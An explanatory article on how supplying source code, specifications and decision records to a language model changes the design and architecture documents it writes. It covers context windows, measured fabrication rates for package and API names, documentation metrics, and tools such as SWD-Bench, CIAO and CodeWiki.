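# How supplying project documentation to a language model changes the technical documents it writes

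## What it means to ground a model in project documents

An engineer can type one sentence asking a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to design a new billing service and get several well-organised pages within minutes. Whether those pages describe the engineer's own system or a generic billing service depends largely on what else the request included. Grounding means supplying source material with the request, such as source code, specifications and records of earlier decisions, so that the answer is based on it. This doesn't require changing the model, and anyone who has pasted a file into a chat and asked for a summary has done it.

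### Tokens, the context window and trained-in knowledge

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be single characters or whole short words. Longer words break up into several tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters, and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words. In code, indentation, brackets and compound names like `retry_backoff_ms` also use tokens, so these ratios are only good for estimates.

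The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle in one request, counting both what it reads and what it writes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification page for a model from September 2026, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, divided into at most 922,000 for input and at most 128,000 for output. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which uses part of the window too.

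The window keeps nothing from one request to the next. A chat assistant seems to remember the start of a conversation because the application sends the earlier messages again each time. Text that never reaches the window has no effect on the answer, which is easy to miss in practice. In *20 posts tagged “long-context”*, the programmer Simon Willison describes sending every Python file of an open-source project, about 63,000 tokens, to a small model running on a Mac in January 2025 and asking for a detailed description of the code. The reply seemed to cover only the last file. The model's developers had built it for inputs of up to a million tokens, but the program hosting it had a default limit of 2,048, and the usage report showed exactly 2,048 tokens of input.

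Besides the request, the model draws only on trained-in knowledge, which is the information stored during training in its weights, the numbers that determine its output. This knowledge is broad and includes how common databases work, what a billing service normally needs and what a design document normally looks like. It does not include a private repository (the stored collection of a project's code, configuration, documents and history) that was never in the training data. It also excludes anything after a cutoff date. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, and its trained-in knowledge ends on 18 May, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, an entry in a software directory. On its release day, the model therefore lacked six months of changes even to famous open-source projects. Famous projects also complicate experiments, because a model that receives no documents about them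 may still have been trained on their code.

### Grounding as a change of condition

A model writes a draft one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a whole draft $y = (y_1, \dots, y_n)$:

$$p_\theta(y \mid \text{request}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid \text{request}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

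The vertical bar means "given", and $\theta$ stands for the weights. Grounding puts more text to the right of the bar:

$$p_\theta(y \mid \text{request}, \text{documents}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(y_t \mid \text{request}, \text{documents}, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The weights $\theta$ are the same in both lines, so if the next request leaves out the documents, the first formula applies again and the documents have no effect on the output. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a project's text, would change the weights.

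Suppose a draft has reached the words "The service stores sessions in". Without documents, the model spreads its probability over products commonly used for this, such as Redis and PostgreSQL. If the request contains the project's deployment file, and that file lists one database, most of the probability should move there. The model conditions each token on the ones before it, so a draft that names Redis in its second paragraph will probably go on to explain, correctly, how Redis should expire old sessions and what happens when it fails, even though the project may not use Redis.

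For an ideally consistent model, one could also write the ungrounded case as a mixture:

$$p(y \mid \text{request}) = \sum_{d} p(d \mid \text{request})\, p(y \mid \text{request}, d)$$

Here $d$ runs over every set of project documents that might lie behind such a request. Nobody can compute this sum, and real models are not that consistent, but I still think it is a useful intuition. Without documents, a model writes a draft for some plausible project, and there is no particular reason for that project to be the one at hand.

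 Adding documents narrows the mixture.

Project documents narrow the range of text a model is likely to write, but they don't guarantee that the text is correct. They shift the probabilities, and out-of-date documents shift them towards an out-of-date answer. The model conditions on the text in the same way however it was supplied. A user can paste it in, or a retrieval system can search a larger collection and supply only the passages that look relevant. An agent, meaning a model that works in steps and uses tools, can open files one after another, so the text it conditions on grows as it works.

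Willison gives a fairly pure example from April 2025. He gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading Google model, the full repository of the same open-source project and a long discussion thread about a complicated restructuring of it, and asked it to think the problem over and propose code. The input was 202,680 tokens, about nineteen times the length of the 10,460-token answer. Among other things, the answer raised the need to move old database records into the new layout, which Willison had not yet considered. He reports no run of the same request without the repository, so we can't tell how much of the answer came from the code, the thread or the model's training.

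### What the documents contain

Software teams use the names of their documents loosely, and one company's specification is another's design document. The usual meanings are these.

A design document describes what a system or a change will do, how the team will build it and why they chose that approach. It typically covers the problem, the goals, what the team has decided to leave out, the parts and their connections, the data they store, the alternatives, the risks and the release plan. A specification states the system's required external behavior, including which inputs it accepts, what it returns, how fast it responds and what happens on an error. It often leaves the construction open, so two quite different programs can satisfy the same specification. An architecture decision record (ADR) is much shorter, often a page, and records a single decision, the circumstances that led to it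 and the consequences the team expected. It usually also has a status, because a later ADR can replace it.

The statements in all of these fall into three kinds. Take an invented service that sends notifications to customers:

- Structure is what exists. "Three workers read jobs from a PostgreSQL table."
- Behaviour is what the system does. "A worker retries a failed delivery five times and doubles the wait each time."
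- Rationale is why the team did it that way, including what it rejected. "We chose a table over a separate message queue because the operators already back up PostgreSQL."

Structure and behaviour are treated separately because a reader would check them in different ways. To check the structure, a reader can open the configuration and count the workers. Checking behaviour takes more effort because the reader has to follow the code or run it. The code determines what the service does, while the specification determines what it ought to do. If the code retries three times and the specification requires five, a draft can be right about one and wrong about the other.

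Rationale is the hardest thing to confirm. A line of code that sets five retries looks the same whether the team studied a month of outages or copied the number from a tutorial. Confirming the reason requires a written record, such as an ADR, an earlier design document, a discussion thread or, occasionally, a code comment. But a model can produce a plausible reason for almost any design, even if nobody had a reason for choosing it.

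Real sentences often combine different kinds of claim. "To survive the loss of a data centre, the service keeps two copies of the table" makes one claim about structure and another about rationale. The two copies may well exist even if the reason is a fabrication, meaning a statement about the project that the model made up. Scoring the whole sentence as right or wrong would hide that difference.

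### How much of a project fits

The leading models of late 2026 all have context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists that size for every current model, from Claude Fable 5.2 down to Haiku 5.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as its new frontier model, and TrustList gives it the same limits that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 models come from AI Toolbox (2026), a maker of browser extensions that checks its numbers against Google's documentation. They are in line with the model card for a slightly older and lighter model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), which has a window of up to a million tokens and an output of 64,000.

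| Model | Context window (tokens) | Maximum output (tokens) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 million | 128,000 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 input | 128,000 | TrustList |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon and Neon | 1,048,576, shared by input and output | 65,536 by default | AI Toolbox |

The Gemini output figure is only a default. Argon can write up to 1,048,576 tokens, according to *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, a Chinese news report on its release (杨, 2026), though the input, reasoning and answer must share one window. These limits apply to developers who call the models from their own software. In the Gemini app, a user without a paid plan gets 32,000 tokens, according to AI Toolbox.

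Context windows were far smaller until recently. In December 2023, according to Willison's running record, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 accepted 200,000 tokens. Google previewed a million with Gemini 1.5 in February 2024, OpenAI reached about the same with GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and Anthropic made a million generally available for two of its models in March 2026. The leading windows have stayed near that size since. Output limits kept rising for longer, from 8,192 tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 32,768 for GPT-4.1 and 128,000 for the current Claude and GPT models. By Google's ratio, 8,192 tokens is roughly 5,000 to 6,500 words, which is tight for a detailed design document. The 128,000-token limit is at least around 77,000 words, which is more than a reader would have the patience to read.

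As for the input, a rough estimate goes a long way. Assume 10 tokens for a line of code. (By the four-character rule that is a 40-character line, which seems fair for code with its many short lines.) Then 50,000 lines take

$$50{,}000 \times 10 = 500{,}000 \text{ tokens},$$

or half of a one-million-token window. Setting aside 128,000 tokens for the answer leaves 372,000 for specifications, ADRs and earlier design documents, somewhere between 220,000 and 300,000 words. That is a lot of documentation. But the estimate leans heavily on the assumed 10. At 15 tokens a line the same code takes 750,000 tokens and leaves 122,000 for everything else, and at 20 it fills the window alone.

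Counting lines of code also leaves out much of what a repository holds. Willison's Python files came to about 63,000 tokens in January 2025, and the full repository with one discussion thread came to more than three times that in April. Growth in the repository, the thread itself and differences in tokenization between models explain some of the gap, but documentation and other files probably account for a good part of it. The April request would have exceeded Claude 2.1's context window by a few thousand tokens.

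Google's 2025 report *Gemini 2.5* describes its models as able to process whole codebases, but a codebase must fit within a model's input limit. At an estimated 10 tokens a line, GPT-6.2 Astra's limit is about 92,000 lines, and the free Gemini app's is about 3,000, minus the space needed for the answer. Even when a codebase fits, accuracy can fall as the input grows, and long requests cost more. 杨 reports that Gemini 4 Argon helped Google's Chrome team restructure tens of millions of lines of code. Ten million lines would take 100 million tokens, or about a hundred full context windows, so the model's window can have held only a small part of that code at any one time.

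## What is lost when the model has no project documents

A model with no project documents still writes a complete draft. Where the draft needs a fact about the project, the model either writes something that would fit almost any project or makes the fact up.

### One request, with and without three files

Take an invented service called Tidetable, which a team of three runs and which supplies tide times to sailing apps. The team wants to add rate limiting, a cap on how many requests one client can send in a given time, to its public interface, and asks a model for a design document. Three short files bear on the question:

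- `deploy.yaml`, the deployment file, lists two copies of the web server, a load balancer that spreads requests between them, and one PostgreSQL database.
- `api.md` specifies the public interface. Each client sends its key in a header (a labelled line at the top of a request) called `X-Tide-Key`, and every error reply has the fields `code` and `message`.
- `adr-004.md` records the decision to remove Redis, a fast in-memory data store, and to run nothing besides PostgreSQL, because nobody had time to look after a second data store.

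The table shows five sentences from a draft written without the project files next to the matching sentences from a draft written with them. The project and both drafts are invented.

| Without the files | Mark | With the files | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rate limiting protects the service from abuse and ensures fair access." | Generic | "A limit on each key stops one sailing app from using up both servers." | Grounded |
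| "The existing Redis cluster will hold the request counters." | Fabricated | "A PostgreSQL table will hold the counters, because ADR 4 rules out a second data store." | Grounded |
| "The limiter reads the client's key from the `Authorization` header." | Fabricated | "The limiter reads the client's key from `X-Tide-Key`." | Grounded |
| "A client over the limit receives status 429." | Generic | "A client over the limit receives status 429, with the usual `code` and `message` fields." | Grounded |
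| "We chose 100 requests a minute based on current traffic." | Fabricated | "We chose 60 requests a minute based on current traffic." | Fabricated |

A generic sentence would be just as true in another project's document. The sentence about status 429 is correct, since 429 is the standard web reply for "too many requests", but the engineers already knew that. A reader can trace a grounded sentence to a line in a file. The last row is fabricated in both drafts because none of the three files contains traffic figures. Missing history can also make a draft longer, since models that write architecture decision records (ADRs) without the earlier ones tend to write too much.

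The Redis sentence is a fabrication because of the word "existing". "We propose to add Redis" would be a poor proposal for this team, but it would make no false claim. A design document mixes statements about the present system with proposals for a future one, so a reviewer has to work out which kind each sentence is before checking it. The guess about the `Authorization` header is wrong here, but many services do use that header, so the same guess would have been right on another project. A reader can't tell a lucky guess from a sourced statement without opening the specification.

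The files together also support conclusions that no single file states. If each of the two servers kept its own count, a client could make up to $2 \times 60 = 120$ requests a minute despite a limit of 60. Without `deploy.yaml`, the model might still mention that services with several servers need a shared counter, but it could not determine whether Tidetable runs on several servers.

### How often models invent names

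Most published fabrication rates come from code, because a script can check names in code. Programs load packages, ready-made pieces of software that anyone can download from a public registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript). If a model names a package that the registry has never listed, the model made it up. A script can't check the name of a private company's Redis cluster this way, because no public registry lists those clusters.

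Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the packages they named against the live registries. Depending on the model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions referred to packages that didn't exist. The questions came from an earlier experiment by Spracklen and colleagues on models from 2023 and 2024, in which commercial models averaged 5.2% and models with downloadable weights averaged 21.7%. The highest rates have disappeared, at least among leading models, since DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, had a rate of 4.8%. The lowest rate for any model has hardly changed, from 3.59% in the earlier experiment to 3.63% in 2026. Churilov ran the tests in April, before the flagship models of late 2026 came out, so those models may do better.

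Even this check is easy to get wrong. Earlier versions of the paper used package lists from 2025 and counted some correct import statements as inventions. When Churilov fixed both problems in November 2026, every model's measured rate of inventions fell by about a fifth.

Those questions were about public software, which training data covers well. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared public and private code directly. Four small models had to fill in a missing call (an instruction to run another piece of code) in each of 200 pieces of code from an internal Huawei project. Half of the missing calls were to outside libraries and half were to the project's own functions. The error rate was 12.75% on the library calls and 85.25% on the project's own. Errors included misusing functions that exist, so not all of the 85.25% were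 invented functions.

The models in that study date from 2023, so the exact figures are out of date, but the cause of the errors remains in late 2026. In one of the study's examples, the correct call was `willReact`, but a model wrote `isReacting`, which is also a sensible name. A better model can make a more sensible guess, but it still needs the project's files to know which name the team chose.

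Models often don't flag names they don't recognise. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, tested this by planting made-up names in requests to 17 open models of very different sizes. When packages and features sounded plausible but didn't exist, the smallest models treated them as real in 88% of cases, and the largest in 61%. Size helped far more with requests for something mathematically impossible, where the rate fell from 84% to 32%. This difference seems plausible, since a capable model can work out that a task is impossible but not that a package was never published. Across all types of request, two thirds of the failures came with no caveat. When asked about `dotenv-vault-lite`, a package that doesn't exist, DeepSeek V3.2 produced an installation command, a list of options and a security tip.

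All of these requests contained a trap, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary work. But requests for design documents pose a similar problem because they contain many project-specific names. If Tidetable's engineers write "put the limiter in front of HarbourGate", a model without their files can't tell whether HarbourGate exists or how it works.

### What supplying the documentation changed

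In published measurements, adding the missing names to the request has fixed only part of this problem, and the results have varied widely from case to case.

Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, had eight small models recommend packages for 4,000 programming tasks, first from memory and then with entries retrieved from the package registry. Retrieval lowered the average share of invented packages from 29.7% to 18.1%. The share fell by more than 23 percentage points for Ruby and Rust and by almost 11 for Python, but rose by 12.7 points for JavaScript. With the same retrieval method, the share for the smallest Google model in the test fell from 39.9% to 2.9% in Rust and rose from 33.7% to 60.9% in JavaScript. The researchers suspect that the JavaScript index or its settings caused the increase. These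 models are far smaller than those a team would normally use for a design document, so the direction of the results matters more than their size.

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) examines model-written requests to web services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Each service has a specification that lists its endpoints, the addresses and methods through which it accepts each kind of request. Without the specification, the models tested, mostly older open ones, invented about 31% of the endpoints in a synthetic set of 395 tasks and 29% in a set of 28 tasks from real projects. Supplying extracts from the specification reduced the number of invented endpoints by 82% in the synthetic set but by only 10% in the set from real projects, which is too small to give a reliable result.

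With the extracts, fully correct requests roughly doubled in the synthetic set, to 22%, but barely changed in the real one. Models also began adding `opt_pretty`, a debugging option that Asana's specification lists under every endpoint, to requests that didn't need it. Maninger and colleagues suspect that models treat whatever they receive as a hint to use it. A model writing a design document could similarly include a paragraph on every setting in `deploy.yaml`, whether or not it affects rate limiting.

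At Huawei, according to Chen and colleagues, listing the valid calls in the request reduced the error rate for the project's own functions from 85% to 44%. In *To See is Not to Master*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) supplied exact specifications of every function that a task required, from libraries unlikely to be in the models' training data. On one set of tasks, this raised the share that DeepSeek-V3 solved at the first attempt from 29.95% to 39.04%. These figures measure working code, which is harder to produce than a correct function name. The 39.04% is also a limit on what documentation alone did for that model on those tasks, since retrieval can't do better than supplying exactly the right specifications.

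Results are more encouraging for libraries that have changed since a model's training. In *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026), structured documentation raised the share of code that ran by 57.42% compared with a description of the change alone, and it had a larger effect than model size or prompts that ask for reasoning. Chen and Chen (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, found that for less common libraries, example code helped more than descriptions or parameter lists. For Tidetable, a sample request with its reply might improve the draft more than the prose around it.

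*DoGBench* (2026) found made-up content in 6.1% of submissions, even though agents wrote the documentation. Nearly all the other rates here concern names in code. A design document also contains claims about traffic, people and reasons, which nobody can look up in a registry. There is no obvious reason to expect fewer inventions among those claims.

### Measuring text that is true but empty

Generic text is harder to count than fabrication because nothing in it has to be false. In *On the Quality of AI-Generated Source Code Comments*, Guelman, Leal and colleagues (2026) asked models to write explanatory comments for 415 pieces of Java code and supplied only the piece itself. One piece was a three-line function called `setFixedInput`. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote that it sets whether the input is fixed, which a reader could guess from the name. The original comment gives information that is not in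 the three lines. It explains that with one setting an unknown key returns −1, and that with the other the result is undefined but the code runs faster.

Two of the researchers, both experienced engineers, rated each of GPT-3.5 Turbo's comments against the original on a four-point scale. They gave 58.8% the top score, meaning the comment was at least equivalent to the original, and judged nearly half of those to be better than the original. Before they discussed their disagreements, their ratings had a Cohen's kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They differed fairly often despite sharing a rubric, although rarely by more than one point.

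Guelman and colleagues then checked whether the ratings were related to properties of the code. They used Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation with rating was 0.27 for the code's length, 0.28 for its complexity and 0.23 for its dependencies on other code. They read this as a sign that models write better comments when they have more context, but the evidence is weak. Complexity accounts for only about 8% of the variation in the ranks (0.28 squared). More importantly, they didn't vary how much context a model got for the *same* piece of code, and long functions differ from short ones in many other ways. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also long out of date. The SWD-Bench study below is a newer comparison, with text by Claude Sonnet 4.

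Expert rating is slow (415 comments took 830 separate ratings), so researchers often use an automatic score instead. The oldest ones count words that a text shares with a reference text by a person. BLEU looks at single words and at runs of two, three and four words:

$$\text{BLEU} = b \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the text's $n$-word runs that also occur in the reference, and $b$ is a penalty for texts shorter than the reference and is 1 otherwise. ROUGE is a family of similar scores. One of them, ROUGE-L, uses the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that series has $\ell$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the balanced version of the score is $2\ell/(m+n)$.

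Suppose the reference for Tidetable is "A PostgreSQL table holds the request counters", and two drafts express the point differently:

- "A Redis table holds the request counters" is wrong. It shares six of seven words with the reference, so ROUGE-L is $12/14 \approx 0.86$, and BLEU is $\left(\tfrac{6}{7}\cdot\tfrac{4}{6}\cdot\tfrac{3}{5}\cdot\tfrac{2}{4}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.64$.
- "PostgreSQL stores how many requests each client has made" is right. It shares only one word with the reference, so ROUGE-L is $2/16 \approx 0.13$ and BLEU is 0.

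BERTScore is an attempt to compare meanings. A language model turns each token of both texts into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that tokens with similar uses get similar vectors. The score pairs each token with its closest counterpart in the other text and averages the similarities. Going from the reference's tokens $x_1, \dots, x_m$ to the draft's tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, this gives

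$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j}\, \cos(x_i, y_j)$$

where the cosine is close to 1 for similar vectors. A second average runs in the opposite direction, and the usual score combines the two. BERTScore should treat the correct Tidetable sentence more kindly, because "stores" and "holds" have similar uses. But so do "Redis" and "PostgreSQL", both being data stores, so the wrong sentence would probably lose very little.

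Guelman and colleagues found a correlation with the expert ratings of 0.49 for ROUGE-L and 0.30 for METEOR, an overlap score that also accepts synonyms and shared word stems. For BLEU it was −0.28, so worse comments tended to score higher. Comments that the experts preferred to the originals typically got about 19% on BLEU, and comments that they considered entirely wrong got about 26%. This can happen because a comment that adds something useful contains words that the reference lacks, and BLEU penalizes those words. The problem is worse for design documents, because two good engineers given the same task would write quite different documents, and either could serve as the reference.

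A model judge is a language model that scores another model's text, usually from 1 to 5 on criteria such as completeness and usefulness. It doesn't need a reference text, but a judge without the project's files lacks the same information as a writer without them.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development*, describe a case in which two systems documented pylint, a tool that checks Python code. One, which the researchers call Chat, described each piece of code in isolation. The other, RepoAgent, also gave the model information on how the pieces depend on each other. A model judge gave both texts 5 out of 5. The researchers then blanked out four technical details in a description of one pylint feature and had a model fill them in from each text. It got all four right with RepoAgent's text and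 none with Chat's. The feature depended on functions in three different files. RepoAgent's text explained how they were connected, while Chat's gave only a general description.

This is a single case that the researchers picked to make their point, so it can't show how often judges fail like this. Model judges also do much better when they have the facts. Dasu and colleagues gave their judge a short note with each request explaining what was impossible or didn't exist. After some tuning of its rules, the judge agreed with human labels on 130 of 138 responses. For a design document, the equivalent would be to give the judge the same project files as the writer, and preferably a list of facts to look for.

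### SWD-Bench: scoring documentation by the questions it answers

The fill-in-the-blanks test comes from SWD-Bench, a benchmark Wang and colleagues published in April 2026. It tests documentation of existing code, so it isn't a direct test of design documents, but it shows what a text lacks when its writer saw only a fragment of the project.

The researchers started with about 177,000 pull requests from 12 well-known Python repositories. A pull request is a proposed change that other developers review before it becomes part of the project. They kept those that had added a feature which was still in the code, and this left 4,170 entries. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a description of what the feature does, why it exists and how it works. Three questions follow from the description:

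- Detection: does the repository have this feature?
- Localisation: which files implement it? (Two on average.)
- Completion: what are the missing details in a copy of the description with blanks? (Seven or eight on average.)

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025, answered the questions using passages retrieved from the documentation. To save money the researchers ran a random sample of 480 entries. They scored detection by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on features that are there and on features that aren't, so guessing gives 50%. For localisation they compared the set of files in the answer, $P$, with the correct set $R$:

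$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|P \cap R|}{|P| + |R|}$$

The completion score is the share of blanks filled exactly. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for GPT-4.1 and the second for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with up to 4,096 tokens of retrieved text.

| Documentation available | Detection (%) | Localisation (%) | Completion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 / 50.6 | 29.1 / 31.6 | 17.1 / 19.7 |
| Chat: each snippet in isolation | 54.7 / 60.9 | 64.4 / 63.2 | 25.4 / 27.9 |
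| DocAgent: an agent searches for context | 55.6 / 63.1 | 68.3 / 66.0 | 25.4 / 28.3 |
| RepoAgent: dependency graph in the prompt | 63.8 / 69.5 | 70.2 / 71.1 | 26.9 / 30.1 |
| Human-written documentation | 55.2 / 63.0 | 65.8 / 68.2 | 25.6 / 28.1 |

The first row is a baseline in which the models answered the same questions without any project material. Although these famous projects were very likely in the training data, neither model did better than chance at telling whether a project had a given feature. The models could name some of the files from training alone, perhaps because programmers name files in predictable ways. Training would give a model even less information about a private project.

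All three systems used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the documentation, which makes their rows more comparable. RepoAgent uses a dependency graph, a map of which pieces of code use which others, to put related code into the prompt. Its text beat Chat's by about 9 points on detection and 6 to 8 on localisation. On completion the advantage was only about 2 points, and with even the best text in the table, about 70% of the blanks were wrong or empty. DocAgent, which uses an agent to search for relevant context, was only slightly ahead of Chat except on localisation. Project-wide context seems to have helped the writer record which features exist and where they are, but it helped much less with exact details.

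These systems differ in more than context. Chat had some context too, since it was given the code of every snippet it described. DocAgent's agents check and rewrite their drafts, and RepoAgent has its own structured format. The level of detail also matters. DeepWiki, which summarises whole modules, had access to the entire repository but scored below Chat on all three questions with both models. It also runs on a model that the researchers couldn't choose. The gap between Chat and RepoAgent is therefore better read as a difference between two systems, with context probably a large part of it.

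The generated text also left out things that were in the code. When Wang and colleagues split the 4,096 tokens evenly between source code and RepoAgent's documentation, detection rose to 72.7% and 76.3%, and localisation to 78.2% and 80.4%. Completion rose by less than 2 points.

Scoring by questions also has gaps. A made-up statement doesn't lower the score if no question covers it, and a document that pasted in all the source files would score rather well. The questions for Tidetable would be easy to write (which header identifies a client, how many servers share the traffic, which data stores the team allows). The ungrounded draft would fail them however well it read, but the team couldn't use them to judge whether the proposed design was good.

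The researchers also tried the documentation on actual work. They gave SWE-Agent, an agent that fixes reported software problems, 57 issues from the same repositories. With no generated documentation, just the repository to search, it solved 25. With RepoAgent's text it solved 30, with DocAgent's 28 and with DeepWiki's 27. Five more issues is a relative gain of 20%, but on a small base. Suppose the documentation really made no difference, and each issue whose outcome changed was equally likely to change either way. In the most favourable case exactly five outcomes changed, all for the better, and the chance of five changes all going the same way is

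$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{16}$$

If the agent also failed on some issues that it had solved before, the evidence is weaker than that.

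## Writing architecture documents from source code

Sas, Mitrović and colleagues note in *The Code of Theseus* (2026) that requirements and design documents are often missing, outdated or private, while source code is abundant. Several research groups have therefore built tools that write architecture documents from code alone. An architecture document describes a system as it stands, like the part of a design document that comes before the proposal.

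The tools differ mainly in how much code they give the model for each part of the document. CIAO supplies the whole repository every time, while CodeWiki supplies one module at a time.

### CIAO: the whole repository in every prompt

De Luca, Santilli and colleagues (2026), in *CIAO*, describe a tool whose name stands for "Code In Architecture Out". It works in four steps:

1. A program called Repomix copies the source files into one long text and adds an outline of the folders. The researchers set it to remove code comments and to leave out files without source code, such as build outputs and generated documentation. It keeps configuration files that describe how the system runs.
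2. CIAO prepares eight prompts, one for each section of the document. Each contains general instructions, instructions for that section and the entire flattened repository. The general instructions tell the model to act as a "Meticulous Software Architect" and not to invent anything that isn't in the repository.
3. The model answers all eight prompts in parallel.
4. CIAO joins the answers and turns the diagrams, which the model writes as text, into images.

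Three experts helped to design the eight sections, drawing on published standards for architecture documents:

- System overview: what the system is for and what it covers.
- Architectural context: its users and the outside systems it deals with.
- Containers: the programs and data stores that have to run for the system to work.
- Components: the modules inside those programs and the links between them.
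- Code level: the files and folders that implement each component.
- Cross-cutting concerns: matters such as security, logging and configuration that affect many parts.
- Quality attributes and rationale: what the design is good at, and why the team chose it.
- Deployment: the machines and environments the system runs on.

The filter in step 1 would keep Tidetable's `deploy.yaml` but would probably remove its `adr-004.md`, which records why the team has no Redis, because that file contains no source code.

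With this design, every section can draw on any line of code. But the model reads the repository eight times and writes each section without seeing the others. This may be why 10 of the 22 developers who tested CIAO agreed that its documents contained too much repetition or unnecessary information. A few also pointed out inconsistencies between sections.

### How developers rated documents about their own code

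Each of the 22 developers contributed a repository they had worked on, read the document that CIAO wrote about it and rated its accuracy on a five-point scale. CIAO used GPT-5, which the researchers had chosen over Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral Large 2 after a trial on three repositories. The table counts "agree" and "strongly agree" as positive ratings, and "disagree" and "strongly disagree" as negative.

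| Part of the document | Accuracy ratings, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Components | 19 positive |
| Cross-cutting concerns | 19 positive |
| Component diagram | 18 positive |
| Containers | 17 positive |
| Code level | 17 positive |
| System overview | 4 negative |
| Use case diagram (part of the context section) | 4 negative |
| Code-level diagram | 4 negative |
| Architectural context | 3 negative |
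| Deployment diagram | 2 negative |

Developers mostly accepted the parts that a reader can check against files. Among the written sections, the overview and the external context drew the most disagreement. The code contains little direct evidence for either. A sailing app's repository, for example, may not show who uses the app or which harbour office supplies its data. The differences are small, though, since 19 and 17 differ by only two people. Most developers did not reject even the worst-rated parts.

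The code-level diagram doesn't fit this pattern, because everything it should show is in the code. The developers' comments suggest that a model can draw a diagram badly even when it has all the facts. Diagram errors were by far the most common complaint, with 32 mentions, and one developer found a class diagram cut short with some classes missing.

On the general questions, 15 developers agreed that the document gave valuable insights into the architecture and 14 would consider using it in their own project, but only 11 would use it as a reliable reference.

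De Luca and colleagues didn't ask the same developers to rate a document written without the code, for example from only the project's name and a sentence about its purpose, so these ratings can't show how much the code contributed. The missing comparison matters most for cross-cutting concerns, which tied for first place. Most web applications read their settings from a configuration file and write errors to a log, so a generic section might also have scored well.

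The developers came from the research team's networks. Fifteen were researchers, 5 were PhD students and only 2 worked as software developers. They knew their repositories, so they were well placed to notice mistakes, but they may have rated the document more generously than strangers would. They judged whether it seemed accurate to them, and nobody counted the errors.

Removing the comments made this a purer test of what a model can learn from code, but it also removed one of the few places in a source file where a programmer might have explained why the code was written that way. A team using such a tool would have little reason to remove them. One of the developers suggested that CIAO should check its text against existing documentation.

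On average, a complete document took three minutes and cost $1.19 in model fees, with costs ranging from $0.35 to $2.48. Paying an engineer to check the result would cost much more. But 19 of the 22 projects were small, with fewer than 10,000 lines of code.

### Did the largest repository fit?

One repository, the web interface of a security training tool, had 238,951 lines, or about 2.4 million tokens at the earlier estimate of 10 tokens a line. Even GPT-6.2 Astra accepts only 922,000 tokens as input. The repository would fit only if its lines averaged fewer than four tokens, or about 15 characters.

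The costs also suggest that the model didn't read all of the largest repository, which contains 61% of the 390,638 lines in the 22 repositories. The 22 documents cost about $26 together, so even if this repository's document was the one that cost $2.48, it accounted for less than a tenth of that. Some of the cost is for writing, which doesn't grow much with the size of the repository, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

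De Luca and colleagues don't explain how the repository fitted. Perhaps the filters dropped large files that the line count includes, or perhaps the software cut off the text at some limit. If the text was cut off, the developer rated an architecture document that the model wrote from only part of the repository. One such case among 22 wouldn't change the ratings much, but it leaves CIAO almost untested on large projects.

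This approach cannot handle repositories of a million lines. *ArchAgent* (2026) notes this limit for models with 128,000-token windows, and it also applies to models with million-token windows.

### CodeWiki: a page for each module, then the overview

*CodeWiki* (Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2025) avoids the limit by dividing the code first. A program that uses no language model reads the source files and builds a dependency graph, in which an arrow runs from each function or class to those it depends on. Functions or classes with no incoming arrows are likely entry points, such as a command that a user types or an address that other programs call.

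A model then groups the parts by feature into a tree of modules. At this stage it receives only the parts' names, which take up far less space than the code.

For each module at the bottom of the tree, an agent reads the source code and writes a page. It can also follow the arrows to look up code elsewhere. If a module is too complicated for one agent, it divides the module and passes the pieces to other agents, up to three levels deep. Hoang and colleagues limit a single module to 32,768 tokens, or about 3,300 lines by the same estimate.

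In the last step, the model works upwards. It describes a larger module using the pages on its parts, the module tree and the dependencies, then writes the overview of the repository from the pages below it. The overview of a very large system can therefore still fit into a normal request. But because the model is working from summaries, if a page leaves out a time limit, the overview will probably leave it out too, and a mistake in a page can be repeated in the pages above it.

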